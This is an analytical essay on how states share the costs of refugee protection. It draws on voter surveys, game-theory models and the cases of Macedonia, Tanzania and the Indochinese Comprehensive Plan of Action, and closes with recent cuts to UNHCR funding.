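Voters have less reason than governments to hide how much they would accept if other countries did their part. *Europeans support a proportional allocation of asylum seekers* (Bansak, Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2017) reports a survey of 17,883 eligible voters in 15 European countries, conducted at the height of the refugee crisis that began in 2015. Respondents chose between three ways of dividing asylum applications. The existing rule gave each application to the country the person first entered. The alternatives were to give every country an equal number, or a number proportional to its capacity, based on factors such as population and national income.

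Bansak and colleagues randomly divided the respondents into four groups. In the group that received no further information, 72 per cent chose proportional allocation, 18 per cent the existing rule and 10 per cent equal numbers. Proportional allocation had majority support in every country, from 58 per cent in Germany to 87 per cent in Greece. A second group first read about the existing rule and the arguments over it, which made almost no difference.

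The third group saw how many applications their own country would receive under each option. British respondents, for example, were told that the UK would receive about 38,700 under the existing rule, 43,200 if every country took equal numbers and 159,600 under proportional allocation. In this group, support for proportional allocation fell to 56 per cent, while 27 per cent preferred the existing rule and 17 per cent preferred equal numbers. Ten of the 15 countries would have received more people under proportional allocation, but it still had more support than the existing rule in all ten except the Czech Republic, Poland and the United Kingdom.

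*Fairness versus egotism*, an article in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, reports the results by country. When Czech respondents learned that proportional allocation would raise their country's intake almost 25-fold, three-quarters preferred the existing rule. In Switzerland, support for proportional allocation began at nearly 80 per cent but fell by more than 20 points when people heard that it would add some 2,000 asylum seekers to the existing 37,000, an increase of about 5 per cent. In Germany, which would have received fewer people, support rose by 10 points.

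Most of these voters would accept more asylum seekers in their own country if other countries took their share, whereas a pure free-rider would choose whichever option sent the fewest there. But the survey asked how to divide a fixed number of asylum seekers, not whether Europe should protect more of them. Even respondents who wanted fewer asylum seekers in general preferred proportional allocation to the existing rule, so the answers may reflect views about fairness between countries more than concern for refugees. A majority did not want their own country to take in more in any of the 15 countries.

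In *How economic, humanitarian, and religious concerns shape European attitudes toward asylum seekers* (2016), 18,000 voters in 15 countries judged 180,000 profiles of invented asylum seekers, which varied at random on nine characteristics. The voters favoured people with severe vulnerabilities and consistent accounts of why they had fled, which suggests humanitarian concern. They also favoured people who were likely to find work. According to *Open Hearts and Closed Minds* (2017), a summary by the researchers' own institute, the Immigration Policy Lab, Muslims were 11 percentage points less likely to be accepted than otherwise similar Christians, and this gap was twice as large among voters on the political right as among those on the left.

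Europeans' willingness to accept refugees seems to last. Immigration Policy Lab's *European Support for (Some) Asylum Seekers Proves Surprisingly Durable* (2023) compared two rounds of surveys in 15 European countries, six years apart. Support stayed stable or increased despite repeated crises, and it extended well beyond Ukrainians. Because the surveys were about whom people would accept, they strengthen the evidence for concern more than the finding about fair shares.

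People give up nothing by answering a survey, and governments have done much less than the answers would allow. Lutz and colleagues note that states hardly carried out the scheme the EU adopted in 2015 to distribute asylum seekers. Bansak and colleagues had argued that politicians had little reason to fear voters over a reform of this kind, but their survey measured how many people held each view, not how much the issue would affect their vote. Right-wing nativist parties campaign on asylum because it wins them support. Voters who mildly favour a fair distribution probably won't change parties over it, but voters who strongly oppose one might, so a government that wants to be re-elected may side with the opponents even if they are outnumbered.

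## Why do the costs land on neighbouring countries?

Neighbouring countries shelter most of the world's refugees. If refugee protection were a Prisoner's Dilemma between equal states, no state would admit anyone. That model can explain why there is too little protection, but not why the same few governments provide most of it.

Betts blames the assumption that the players are equals. He prefers to model the world as a whole with the suasion game, a two-player model that the political scientist Lisa Martin and others had used for dealings between a strong state and a weak one.

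### A weaker state and a stronger one

Each of the two states in the game can cooperate or refuse. The weaker state, which is near the conflict, cooperates by hosting refugees, and the stronger state, which is far away, cooperates by paying a fair share. Each state ranks the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and the weaker state's number is listed first.

| | Stronger state pays | Stronger state does not pay |
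|---|---|---|
| **Weaker state hosts** | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Weaker state refuses** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The weaker state hosts because it does better by hosting whether or not the stronger state pays. If the stronger state pays, hosting gives the weaker state its best outcome (4) and refusing its third-best (2). If the stronger state doesn't pay, hosting gives the weaker state its second-best outcome (3) and refusing its worst (1).

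The stronger state can also work out that the refugees will have a host, so it compares paying (3) with not paying (4) and keeps its money. The game ends in the top right cell, where neither state can do better by changing its choice alone. This is the stronger state's best outcome but only the second-best for the weaker one, which is left with a grievance.

A government might prefer hosting refugees without help to refusing them because it has little control over its border. People fleeing a war will probably cross anyway, and a government that refuses responsibility for them still has them on its territory and loses the small amount of aid donors were offering. Betts compares this to trade, where a small country that answers a large country's tariff with its own mostly hurts itself. He says Southern hosts can accept what donors offer or harm themselves by refusing it.

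### What a threat could change

The weaker state has some leverage, as the bottom row of the table shows. If it refused to host, the stronger state would rather pay (2) than have neither state act (1). Suppose the weaker state could bind itself to host only if the stronger state pays. The stronger state would then get 3 by paying (top left cell) and 1 by not paying (bottom right), so it would pay, and the weaker state would get its best outcome.

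The threat has to be conditional, because a government that refused whatever others did would end up with 2, which is worse than hosting alone.

A threat to refuse also has to be believable, and in a single round it isn't. Once the stronger state has declined to pay, hosting ranks 3 for the weaker state and refusing ranks 1, so hosting is again the better option. Betts notes that refusing could make sense if the game is repeated, because a state might accept a loss now to improve its bargaining position later. As a rough estimate, if we treat the ranks as amounts, which strictly they are not, refusing for one year leaves the weaker state 2 worse off. If the stronger state then gives in and pays every year, the weaker state gains 1 a year, so it recovers its loss after two years and is ahead from the third. A poor government facing an election soon may not be able to wait that long.

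The threat to close the border works only if the stronger state would rather pay than see the border closed. A state with mild concern for refugees and no other stake may prefer the closed border, in which case it won't pay even if it fully believes the threat.

Betts warns against reading the game too literally, because real governments do not choose once and at the same moment. Still, a weak host can make its cooperation conditional, as Macedonia did in 1999.

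### Macedonia's border in 1999

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to stop Serbian violence against the Albanian majority in Kosovo. Within nine weeks nearly 860,000 Kosovo Albanians had fled or been expelled, 444,600 of them to Albania, 344,500 to Macedonia (now North Macedonia) and 69,900 to Montenegro. These figures come from *The Kosovo refugee crisis*, an independent evaluation commissioned by UNHCR (Suhrke, Barutciski and colleagues, 2000). About half a million of the refugees arrived in the first two weeks.

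Albania let everyone in. Macedonia had a Slav majority and an Albanian minority, and its government feared that the refugees, who soon amounted to more than a tenth of the population, would upset the balance between them and might never leave. At the end of March it stopped admitting refugees freely, and tens of thousands of people were stuck at the Blace crossing, in the strip between the two countries' border posts. According to the journal Forced Migration Review, they stood in the rain within range of Serbian snipers and artillery during several days of negotiations, and the Macedonian authorities kept aid organisations away from them.

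Macedonia's government wanted assurances that other states would help. It argued that the countries bombing Yugoslavia had some responsibility for the refugees, and it had leverage because thousands of NATO troops were on its territory. It occasionally threatened in public to demand that they leave. Suhrke and colleagues call this threat a critical factor in the negotiations over admission. The threat was fairly believable, since Macedonia had already refused to let the United States station Apache attack helicopters there.

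The United States led the effort to find places for refugees elsewhere. Within days of the blockage, aircraft had carried thousands of people to Turkey, Germany and Norway, and NATO troops had put up camps inside Macedonia. By the end of the emergency in June, the Humanitarian Evacuation Programme had taken almost 92,000 people to 29 countries. *Why Do States Share The Burden During Refugee Emergencies?* (Ineli-Ciger, 2015) puts the total at nearly 96,000 people and 28 states. By either count, more than a quarter of those who entered Macedonia left for another country within about eleven weeks.

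Macedonia kept using its border as leverage. According to the International Crisis Group, a research organisation cited by Ineli-Ciger, the government mostly slowed admissions drastically, and later closed the border for short periods to compel European states to share the burden. This fits the suasion game with a conditional threat fairly well, as does the treatment of Albania, which had made no threat. Albania was sheltering 100,000 more people than Macedonia, yet European governments proposed to send it some of Macedonia's refugees as well. They paid for camps in Albania, where Italy alone built 19 for some 32,000 people, but they did not evacuate refugees from there on a similar scale.

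The threat was one of several influences. Television pictures of expulsions by train had stirred the public in Western countries, and Canada and the Nordic states pressed for evacuation on humanitarian grounds. Some governments competed to take people in. NATO members also needed to show that they were helping the victims of a war they were fighting, and several of them wanted a camp of their own to show visiting politicians. NATO also had leverage over Macedonia, which relied on it for protection against Yugoslavia, and bad publicity over Blace made the Macedonian government more cooperative.

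Most frontline states have no foreign army on their soil to expel. Suhrke and colleagues expected evacuations like this one to remain rare, because Western publics are less willing to take in people from farther away and Western governments promote such programmes only when they are involved in the conflict. Before the numbers at Blace became unmanageable, European governments had wanted to keep the refugees in the Balkans. In Luxembourg on 7 April, EU ministers still called protection within the region their main principle.

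The refugees suffered much of the harm from the threat, but the game's payoffs leave them out. *Lessons from the Kosovo refugee crisis* (Barutciski and Suhrke, 2001) reports that human rights activists objected to making asylum conditional on burden-sharing. UNHCR objected too. Its governing committee had affirmed months earlier that access to asylum should not depend on burden-sharing arrangements, and the agency worried that an exception for Macedonia would weaken the rule everywhere. The United States and Britain thought UNHCR was being dogmatic.

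The evaluation is sympathetic to UNHCR but points out a drawback of its position. People waited in the no-man's-land for days at a time while camps in Albania stood empty, and UNHCR staff insisted that nobody be sent to Albania against their will. Few refugees agreed to go, especially once flights to Western countries were on offer. A strict rule protects refugees elsewhere from governments that would like to copy Macedonia, but it may leave the people at the border with no asylum at all.

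### How distant states keep refugees away

Refugees from Kosovo could easily reach Macedonia because the two share a border. A distant state can make itself harder to reach, and the law gives it a reason to do so. The duty of non-refoulement falls mainly on the state where a refugee arrives, so a government that prevents arrivals avoids most of the obligation without openly breaking the rule.

Visa rules are a major reason that refugees stay in neighbouring countries. Few governments issue visas for the purpose of claiming asylum, and many require visas from nationals of countries at war. Governments also fine airlines and ferry companies that bring in passengers without the right papers, so check-in staff, who aren't trained to decide who is a refugee, turn away anyone who might incur a fine. A family in Khartoum that can afford three tickets to Paris will therefore probably go overland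 to Chad or Egypt, or pay a smuggler.

A coastguard may stop refugees who travel by sea. Italy intercepted boats in the Mediterranean and took the passengers back to Libya, and in 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it in *Hirsi and Others v. Italy*. As Ineli-Ciger explains, the judgment established that a state can violate the European Convention on Human Rights even on the high seas, if it returns people to a place where they risk torture or inhuman treatment. The ruling limits what a European navy may do itself, but it is less clear how far it limits a government that persuades the country of departure to stop the boats.

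After refugees arrive, many states refuse to examine a claim if the applicant passed through a country they consider safe, and send the person back there. The European Union's first-country rule works similarly among its members. Refugees who travel overland pass through neighbouring countries first, so these rules shift responsibility back towards the countries near the conflict. Governments also cut benefits, restrict work or lengthen the wait for family reunion, hoping that people who have a choice will go elsewhere.

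Suhrke and Hans called such measures "beggar-thy-neighbour" policies, a phrase from the history of trade protection. Each state tries to push refugees on to the next one, as countries in a trade war try to push their unemployment abroad. They argued that states are tempted to shift refugees instead of sharing them because it is easy to keep refugees out. Even regional cooperation can amount to shifting. Their example was South-East Asian governments, which pushed away boats of Vietnamese refugees and relied on other countries to resettle those who landed.

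A calculation with invented numbers helps separate the effect of one state's policy from the effect of everybody's. Suppose 99,000 people flee a war. They can stay in one neighbouring country or go on to any of three distant ones, and they divide in proportion to how open each country is. The neighbour has an openness of 3, because it is close, and each distant state has an openness of 1. In the first case, one distant state halves its openness. In the second, all three do.

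| | First distant state | Each of the other two | Neighbouring country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tightens | 16,500 | 16,500 | 49,500 |
| One state tightens | 9,000 | 18,000 | 54,000 |
| All three tighten | 11,000 | 11,000 | 66,000 |

When the first state cuts its intake by 7,500, the other two distant states receive 3,000 of those people between them and the neighbour receives 4,500. This gives the other two a reason to tighten as well, and when they do, the first state loses some of its advantage. All three still receive fewer people than at the start, while the neighbour receives 16,500 more. The distant states are roughly equals, and their contest to be less attractive resembles the arms race that the Prisoner's Dilemma describes. The extra people go to the neighbour because it cannot make itself more distant.

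Diversion is hard to measure because a fall in applications in one country does not show where the missing applicants went. *The Rise and Fall of Asylum* (Hatton, 2009) estimates that tougher policies explained about a third of the fall in applications to Western countries after 2001. Violence and terror in the countries of origin explained much of the variation over time. Policy therefore does deter people from applying, but when governments credit their own strictness for a fall in applications, reduced violence abroad is probably the larger cause. Hatton's estimate does not separate people who went to another rich country from those who stayed in a country bordering the war.

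Some people still come without permission when asylum and visa policies are strict. In *Do restrictive asylum and visa policies increase irregular migration into Europe?*, Mathias Czaika and Mogens Hobolth (2016) used data on apprehensions of irregular migrants in 29 European countries from 2008 to 2011. They estimated that a 10 per cent increase in rejected asylum claims raises the number of irregular migrants by 2 to 4 per cent, and that a 10 per cent increase in refusals of short-stay visas raises irregular border entries by 4 to 7 per cent. Apprehensions are an imperfect measure because they also depend on how hard the police look. If the estimates are about right, some of the people who seem to have been deterred have instead travelled irregularly, and may not have been counted.

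The evidence that restrictive policies reduce applications is reasonably good. The split between rich neighbours and frontline states in the illustration above is still mostly guesswork, because people who never get a visa leave no record of where they wanted to go.

### What the neighbours do about it

States that host refugees without much help may host them poorly. Betts links the lack of burden-sharing to refugees spending years in closed camps near insecure borders, without many of the rights that the Refugee Convention gives them. A government short of money finds it hard to justify spending on foreigners when its own citizens lack schools and clinics. Even host states that receive a good deal of attention spend heavily. According to press reports that Ineli-Ciger collected, Turkey had spent more than $7.5 billion on Syrian refugees by October 2015, and Jordan had spent about $6.6 billion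 since 2011.

Poor conditions also discourage new arrivals. In the late 1980s Hong Kong made detention mandatory for people who came by boat from Vietnam, to deter others from coming. Some hosts go further and close the border. The best-known example is a country that had been famous for its generosity.

Tanzania offered citizenship to 36,000 Rwandan refugees in 1979, and in 1983 its president, Julius Nyerere, received UNHCR's Nansen Medal for service to refugees. *Sharing the Security Burden* (Milner 2000) reports that after the genocide in Rwanda began in April 1994, some 250,000 people crossed a single bridge into Tanzania within 24 hours, and that the number of Rwandans in the camps eventually reached about 700,000. One camp, Benaco, held roughly half a million people, more than any Tanzanian city except the largest.

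On 31 March 1995 Tanzania closed its border with Burundi to keep out Rwandans fleeing violence there. In December 1996 it shut the Rwandan camps and forced most of the people in them to go home. Human rights organisations accused it of violating international refugee law.

The refugee scholar Bonaventure Rutinwa wrote in 1996 that the border was closed mainly because international assistance was inadequate. Milner agrees that aid declined over time, but he thinks money was only part of the problem. Donors had met within 48 hours of the first arrivals, food came quickly from other programmes in the region, and UNHCR's staff remembered the early response with some pride. But no other state would separate the refugees from the men who had carried out the genocide and had mixed with them in the camps. Banditry and attacks on aid convoys increased, and local people lost forests and farmland to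 the camps.

Milner calls this the security burden, and argues that other states can share it just as they share the cost of food. He distinguishes a direct form, in which the war spills over the border, from an indirect form, in which refugees aggravate tensions that the host already had. Tanzania suffered mainly from the direct form, while Macedonia feared the indirect one. If he is right, more money would not have kept Tanzania's border open unless someone had also sent police or soldiers to disarm the camps. It is hard to tell whether insecurity or falling aid led Tanzania to close the border, because insecurity rose while aid fell, and the government was also preparing for its first multi-party election. Others have pointed out that it was unusual for a refugee population to include so many killers, so Tanzania may be a poor guide to how ordinary hosts behave.

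Tanzania's decision does not fit Betts's suasion game, in which the weaker state always does better by hosting. A host can evidently reach a point where hosting alone is worse than refusing. Tanzanian politicians, like Macedonia's, had asked for more international solidarity beforehand, but they had no NATO troops to send away. The expulsion also did the government less harm than it might have. According to Amnesty International, whose account Milner quotes, Tanzania had apparently been encouraged by the lack of foreign criticism when Rwandans returned from Zaire a few weeks earlier. Distant states had been willing to pay something while the camps were open, but they do not seem to have minded much when the camps closed.

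## What happens when one powerful state pays, and when it stops?

According to Betts, Suhrke thought that governments had overcome free-riding on refugees only through a hegemon, a state powerful and interested enough to carry most of a common cost alone. A hegemon resembles the one state in the earlier example that cared enough to pay by itself, except that its reasons may be mostly strategic.

The United States has twice come close to playing this role. After 1945 it led the resettlement of Europeans displaced by the Second World War, although some of the other countries that took part also wanted workers. From 1975 it again led resettlement, this time of people leaving Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. The Indochinese case is more informative because Western interest faded after about ten years and governments had to negotiate a new bargain.

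### The 1979 bargain

Communist governments came to power in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia in 1975. The United States evacuated about 140,000 Vietnamese with close ties to the defeated southern government, and others soon began to leave in small boats. UNHCR's *Flight from Indochina*, a chapter of the agency's history, records about 15,000 Vietnamese seeking asylum in South-East Asia in 1977. In June 1979 alone, more than 54,000 arrived by boat.

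None of the South-East Asian countries where the refugees landed had joined the Refugee Convention. Malaysia and Thailand often pushed boats back to sea, and Singapore let people ashore only if another state guaranteed to resettle them within 90 days. In June 1979 Thai soldiers forced more than 42,000 Cambodians back across the border at Preah Vihear, where at least several hundred died in the minefields. At the end of that month the five members of ASEAN, the regional association, announced they would accept no new arrivals.

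In the suasion game, a weak state hosts refugees whether or not anyone helps, because it can't keep them out. But these governments had already shown they were ruthless enough to keep boats out.

The UN secretary-general called a conference in Geneva, and 65 governments attended on 20 and 21 July. *The Comprehensive Plan of Action for Indochinese Refugees, 1989–1997* (Robinson, 2004) describes what they agreed. Governments raised their resettlement pledges from 125,000 places to 260,000 and promised UNHCR about $160 million in cash and goods. Vietnam agreed to stop illegal departures and let people leave legally through the Orderly Departure Program. The neighbouring countries made no formal commitment on asylum, but under what some called "an open shore for an open door", everyone understood that they would grant it temporarily as long as the refugees soon moved on.

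Pushbacks largely stopped. Resettlement rose from about 9,000 people a month in the first half of 1979 to about 25,000 a month in the second half, and more than 450,000 people left the camps within 18 months. The table shows UNHCR's totals for 1975 to 1995. The last column divides them by each country's approximate population in 1985.

| Country | Indochinese refugees resettled | Share of total | Per 1,000 residents |
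|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 822,977 | 63% | 3.5 |
| Australia | 137,543 | 10% | 8.7 |
| Canada | 137,145 | 10% | 5.3 |
| France | 95,671 | 7% | 1.7 |
| All others | 117,847 | 9% | – |

The United States took nearly two-thirds, which fits Suhrke's claim. But Australia and Canada took more for their size, while Olson and Zeckhauser's reasoning implies that smaller states would have left the job to the largest one. The totals exclude people who flew straight from Vietnam under the Orderly Departure Program. Adding the roughly half a million who went to the United States that way raises the American rate to about 5.6, still well below Australia's.

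China was another exception. It settled about 260,000 people from Vietnam, most of them ethnic Chinese, and let them stay permanently. UNHCR contributed only $8.5 million, or about $33 per person.

### Why the bargain broke down

From 1980 to 1986 more people left the camps each year than arrived, and officials began to hope the crisis was ending. Then arrivals rose sharply in 1987 and 1988, and Western governments did not raise their quotas to match. Casella (2016), in *Managing the “Boat People” Crisis*, lists their reasons: the war had been over for more than ten years, they had other priorities, and the camps held a growing number of people whom no government wanted, including northerners whose departure had little to do with the fall of the south. Some officials also argued that guaranteed resettlement was encouraging people to leave.

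The neighbouring countries responded quickly. In January 1988, Thailand pushed a boatload of Vietnamese back into international waters. According to Carnegie Endowment (1998), which reports a talk by Robinson, this forced governments to look for a new agreement. Hong Kong, where more than 18,000 people landed that year, announced in June that it would detain new arrivals and screen them for refugee status. Malaysia began turning boats away in May 1989.

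Western states had promised resettlement places, and when these ran short, the neighbouring countries stopped granting asylum. Any concern those countries had for the boat people was too weak for them to keep letting boats land for even a few months. Nobody knows how many people drowned as a result.

### The Comprehensive Plan of Action

The new agreement began with four people in Bangkok: an American and an Australian diplomat, a Thai official and UNHCR's local representative. Casella, who worked for UNHCR at the time, says they met at a seminar in May 1988 and then kept meeting informally. They soon concluded that no plan would work without Vietnam. No government would invite the Vietnamese, and UNHCR's high commissioner at first thought an invitation too political. He allowed it only after the head of the American refugee bureau supported it. Vietnam never replied, but several weeks later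 its ambassador and a vice-minister arrived unannounced at the group's hotel.

About 70 governments adopted the Comprehensive Plan of Action in Geneva in June 1989. It joined the promises of three groups of states:

- The countries where people landed would let them ashore, shelter them and decide who was a refugee.
- Western states would resettle everyone recognised as a refugee, and everyone who had arrived before a cut-off date (14 March 1989 in most places).
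- Vietnam would take back those whose claims failed, without punishing them for leaving, and would let many more people emigrate legally.

Western governments resettled nearly all of the 50,670 Vietnamese who had arrived before the cut-off dates, although at least one country had already turned down nearly a quarter of them. About 28 per cent of later applicants, or 32,000 people, gained refugee status, and Western states resettled them too. Robinson puts the number of Vietnamese who went home at more than 80,000, while UNHCR puts it at more than 109,000. Meanwhile, over 400,000 people left Vietnam legally, twice as many as in the programme's first ten years. The cost exceeded $500 million over eight years.

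The number of Vietnamese seeking asylum in the region fell from about 70,000 in 1989 to 41 in 1992. The plan was probably not the only cause. In October 1991, Britain and Vietnam agreed on the return of everyone whose claim Hong Kong had rejected. That same month, the United States said it was ready to seek normal relations with Vietnam, which improved the prospects of people who stayed there. Monthly arrivals in Hong Kong fell from 2,893 in September to seven in November, and it is hard to tell which of the two developments mattered more.

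Not all the neighbouring countries kept their promise. Malaysia's foreign minister chaired the Geneva conference while his government pushed people back out to sea, and Malaysia never resumed asylum for new arrivals. Singapore refused to take part in the screening. Robinson judges that the plan preserved asylum in four of the six places concerned.

### What the United States wanted

Robinson calls international resettlement, "fuelled primarily by commitments from the United States", the engine of the plan. Without resettlement, the neighbouring countries would not have kept the camps open. The United States also persuaded European states and Australia to take refugees, so it contributed more than its own intake.

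Betts attributes American support to strategic interests. By 1984 the ASEAN countries together were the United States' fifth-largest trading partner. They also supplied it with oil from outside the Middle East, and two of them had American military bases. Malaysia and Indonesia, where ethnic relations were already tense, worried about a large influx of ethnic Chinese from Vietnam, so resettling the refugees elsewhere helped keep friendly governments stable. After the Soviet Union stopped supporting Vietnam, the plan also gave Washington a way to start repairing relations with Hanoi.

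Washington also wanted Vietnam to release former soldiers and officials from "re-education" camps and to let the children of American servicemen leave. A senior State Department official told Robinson that cooperation over the prisoners was a condition of American participation. About 140,000 former prisoners and relatives went to the United States during the plan, along with 40,000 of the servicemen's children. The plan did nothing for Cambodians, although 270,000 of them were living in camps on the Thai border.

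Betts concludes that the American commitment did not come purely from concern for refugees, which is a weaker claim than his general one that Northern states did not give for altruistic reasons. Strong private motives can exist alongside real concern. Many Americans felt guilty about the war, and churches and community groups across the country sponsored the first arrivals. By the early 1980s public sympathy was declining and Congress and the White House were cutting support, yet resettlement went on. Concern may have helped to sustain it, but anti-communism would explain much of the same behaviour, and the record does not separate the two.

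### The dispute over returns

The plan depended on sending home people who were not refugees. South-East Asian governments feared being left with them, so they wanted a guarantee of return. The United States would accept only voluntary return because it was unwilling to send anyone by force to a communist country. Malaysia's foreign minister complained that the American position was putting "the very principle of first asylum in peril".

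Before dawn on 12 December 1989, without waiting for an agreement, Hong Kong used more than 100 police and prison guards to put 51 Vietnamese men, women and children on a plane to Hanoi. International protests led Hong Kong to postpone further flights.

The parties held crisis talks in Manila in mid-1990. Sergio Vieira de Mello, the UNHCR official who chaired the plan's steering committee, reminded the Americans of their own interest in its success, and they gave way. According to Dennis McNamara, whom Betts interviewed, the parties agreed not to call the returns either forced or voluntary, and to say only that refugees could not be sent back.

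Betts takes this as evidence that the plan needed UNHCR. In Casella's account of the drafting, the agency's headquarters first hesitated and then wrote a rival text, which the Thai official tore up in front of the delegates. Both could be right, since Betts's evidence mostly concerns the later dispute. In both accounts, UNHCR had no money or places of its own to offer and could only persuade a government that already had a stake in the outcome.

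### The case against the plan

Human rights lawyers objected most to the screening. Acceptance rates ranged from 18.8 per cent in Hong Kong to 53.4 per cent in the Philippines, and differences between the applicants do not easily explain so wide a gap. Arthur Helton, an American refugee lawyer who advised on the procedures, argued that officials did not give applicants the benefit of the doubt. A leader of a Vietnamese-American organisation said that interviews averaged 20 minutes, that competent interpreters were scarce and that some screening officials were corrupt. UNHCR could overrule a refusal and did so for about 1,600 people. It conceded that the procedures were far from perfect but thought the safeguards adequate.

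Conditions in the camps were harsh, partly to make staying less attractive. UNHCR supported cuts to medical and counselling services and ended schooling above primary level. In Hong Kong, the largest camp held 25,000 people behind barbed wire. By the end of 1995, police there had forced just over 2,100 people onto planes, sedating two women on one flight. A Hong Kong official described the flights as a stick to make the others leave voluntarily, so coercion affected more people than the small number who were forcibly returned. The Canadian Council for Refugees, in a resolution titled CCR's *Vietnamese*, warned that the plan was setting a precedent for eliminating refugee situations instead of resolving them.

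UNHCR monitored the people who went back, visiting more than a quarter of them by 1996, and reported no sign of persecution. That counts in the plan's favour, although officials could not easily have learned what happened to everyone who returned. Robinson doubts that the shelter people received in the meantime should be called asylum, since it often amounted to detention before departure.

A powerful state's support got hundreds of thousands of people to safety, on terms that reflected its interests and those of its partners. None of the South-East Asian countries that did the screening later wrote refugee procedures into its own law, and as of 2004 Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore had still not joined the Refugee Convention.

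### The largest donor cuts back

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he suspended the American refugee programme, and his administration cut foreign aid. The United States had been UNHCR's largest donor. The agency's income fell by a quarter, from about $5.2 billion in 2024 to about $3.9 billion in 2025. *UNHCR gets more than $1.5 bn in pledges for 2027* (2026), an AFP report published by Arab News, puts the figures at $5.3 billion and $3.8 billion, and adds that the agency had received about $2.9 billion for 2026 by the start of December.

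American resettlement has shrunk even more. President Biden had set a goal of 125,000 admissions for his last year in office. According to Khaama Press' *Trump Sets US Refugee Cap at 17,500, Prioritizing White South Africans*, the ceiling for the 2026 financial year was 7,500 until May, when it rose to 17,500. Trump kept it at 17,500 for 2027 and reserved the places mainly for Afrikaners, a white South African minority that he considers persecuted. South Africa's government denies that they are persecuted.

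The United States still spends money on refugees. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Tells Congress It Will Admit 17,500 White South African Refugees* (2026) reports that the administration expects to spend about $500 million on the new white South African arrivals. That is a sixth of what UNHCR had received for its work worldwide in 2026. Cold War governments also chose refugees who suited their politics, but far more people qualified.

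### Did other donors fill the gap?

In the simplest public-goods model, when one contributor among many stops, the others replace nearly everything it gave. The departing donor's size makes little difference, as long as the others were already contributing. Germany, the Nordic states and many others were giving to UNHCR before the American cuts, so on this model they should have replaced almost all the lost money.

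UNHCR's annual pledging conferences, at which donors announce early gifts for the coming year, seem at first to confirm this.

| Conference | For the year | Pledges from governments | Among the largest donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2025 | just under $1.16 billion | United States ($200 million), Denmark, Sweden |
| December 2025 | 2026 | $1.161 billion | Denmark, Germany, Japan, Netherlands, Norway |
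| December 2026 | 2027 | $1.227 billion | Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark, Norway, Germany |

DevelopmentAid's *UNHCR receives record level of early funding to support refugees* gives the American pledge for 2025. A year later, *Early donor support tops $1 billion for UNHCR 2026*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), did not name the United States among the top donors, yet UNHCR (2025) reported a slightly higher total than the year before. If the United States pledged nothing on the day those pledges were made, the other donors added at least $200 million, enough to replace its pledge in full.

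But these pledges are under a third of what UNHCR received in 2024, and donors give the rest during the year. A government that pledges in December what it would otherwise have given the following June raises the conference total without giving any more. Total income is the better test, and it fell by $1.3 billion.

The prediction that other donors would replace about 99 per cent of an American cut clearly failed in 2025, when UNHCR had a net loss of $1.3 billion. Others made up about 13 per cent of the cut if it was $1.5 billion, and nothing if it was $1.3 billion or less. Had they replaced 99 per cent, a net loss of that size would have required an American cut of $130 billion, about 25 times UNHCR's income in 2024.

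One year may be too short to judge by, since most donors had fixed their 2025 budgets before they knew what the United States would do. They had more time to adjust for 2026, but UNHCR's income fell again.

Other donors were also cutting their aid, some for reasons unrelated to UNHCR. This could hide a real offset, because a government might have cut its contribution by even more if the United States had kept paying. In the earlier model, total protection is roughly proportional to the weight donors give it relative to everything else they pay for. For the figures to be consistent with full replacement, that weight would have had to fall by about a quarter among the remaining donors in one year, and by more than two-fifths in two years. New demands on budgets might explain part of such a fall, but it seems too fast for them to explain all of it.

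The model fits better when states also value their own contribution. With the numbers used earlier, the remaining states then replace only 9 per cent of a departing state's share. Those inputs were invented, so the closeness to 13 per cent means little, but we should expect a low figure if donors give partly for reputation, influence or the approval of their voters.

The Indochinese case suggests a further reason. The United States had persuaded other governments to take refugees, and when a state like that withdraws, it also stops persuading others. The figures are at least consistent with this. Resettlement arrivals worldwide fell by 107,000 in 2025, and countries other than the United States took about 70,000 people in total, far too few to keep arrivals near their 2024 level.

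More governments have pledged money since. According to Yeni Safak's *UN refugee agency gets record pledges of nearly $1.6B for 2027*, 31 did so in December 2026, up from 22 a year earlier, and the Netherlands more than doubled its pledge. UNHCR's national partners, which raise money from companies, foundations and individuals, promised $360 million, up from $350 million. This brought the total to a record $1.587 billion. Government pledges rose by $66 million in a year, about a twentieth of the income that UNHCR lost between 2024 and 2025.

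Pledges at the conference covered 22 per cent of UNHCR's budget for 2027, compared with almost 18 per cent the year before. Most of that improvement comes from a smaller budget. UNHCR asked for $8.5 billion for 2026 but only $7.1 billion for 2027, which AFP's *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 bn in 2027* calls "much-reduced". The new pledges would cover less than 19 per cent of the 2026 budget.

### Money with conditions attached

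UNHCR also has less freedom to decide where its money goes. Donors can restrict what the agency may spend a gift on, and UNHCR calls a gift "tightly earmarked" if it is for a particular project or sector within a country. The tightly earmarked share of its funds rose from 19 per cent to 51 per cent in five years. At the end of January 2026, tightly earmarked money covered 17 per cent of the year's needs and money with no conditions covered 5 per cent, according to UNHCR's *Global Funding Overview 31 January 2026* (2026).

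Donors have long earmarked aid for strategic reasons. At the 1981 conference on refugees in Africa, they pledged $560 million but attached conditions to all except $144 million, and UNHCR ended up with about $40 million for its most urgent projects. Betts found that the United States directed its money mainly to refugees on the side it favoured in Cold War conflicts.

Earmarking also makes donors worse substitutes for each other. If a clinic in Chad closes because the United States stopped paying for it, a Danish gift tied to a school in Uganda can't reopen it, however large the gift. A donor that cares about particular projects also has less reason to give more when someone else's project closes. The rise in earmarking is therefore consistent with the weak offset, but it doesn't prove that donors' motives have changed, since parliaments may just want clearer evidence of what their money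 bought.

### A floor under protection

In October 2026 Barham Salih, the high commissioner, told UNHCR's executive committee that "protection has a floor", below which the system begins to fail rather than just getting smaller. The agency has cut its staff from 20,000 in 2024 to just under 12,000, according to *Asked to 'do the impossible'*, a Reuters report of the speech in the Straits Times.

Some parts of refugee protection are useless unless they are nearly complete. An unregistered refugee may have no papers to show the police and no claim to rations, and a half-staffed registration office may leave a whole group of arrivals in that position. The models used so far have no such floor, so in them a quarter less money buys a quarter less protection.

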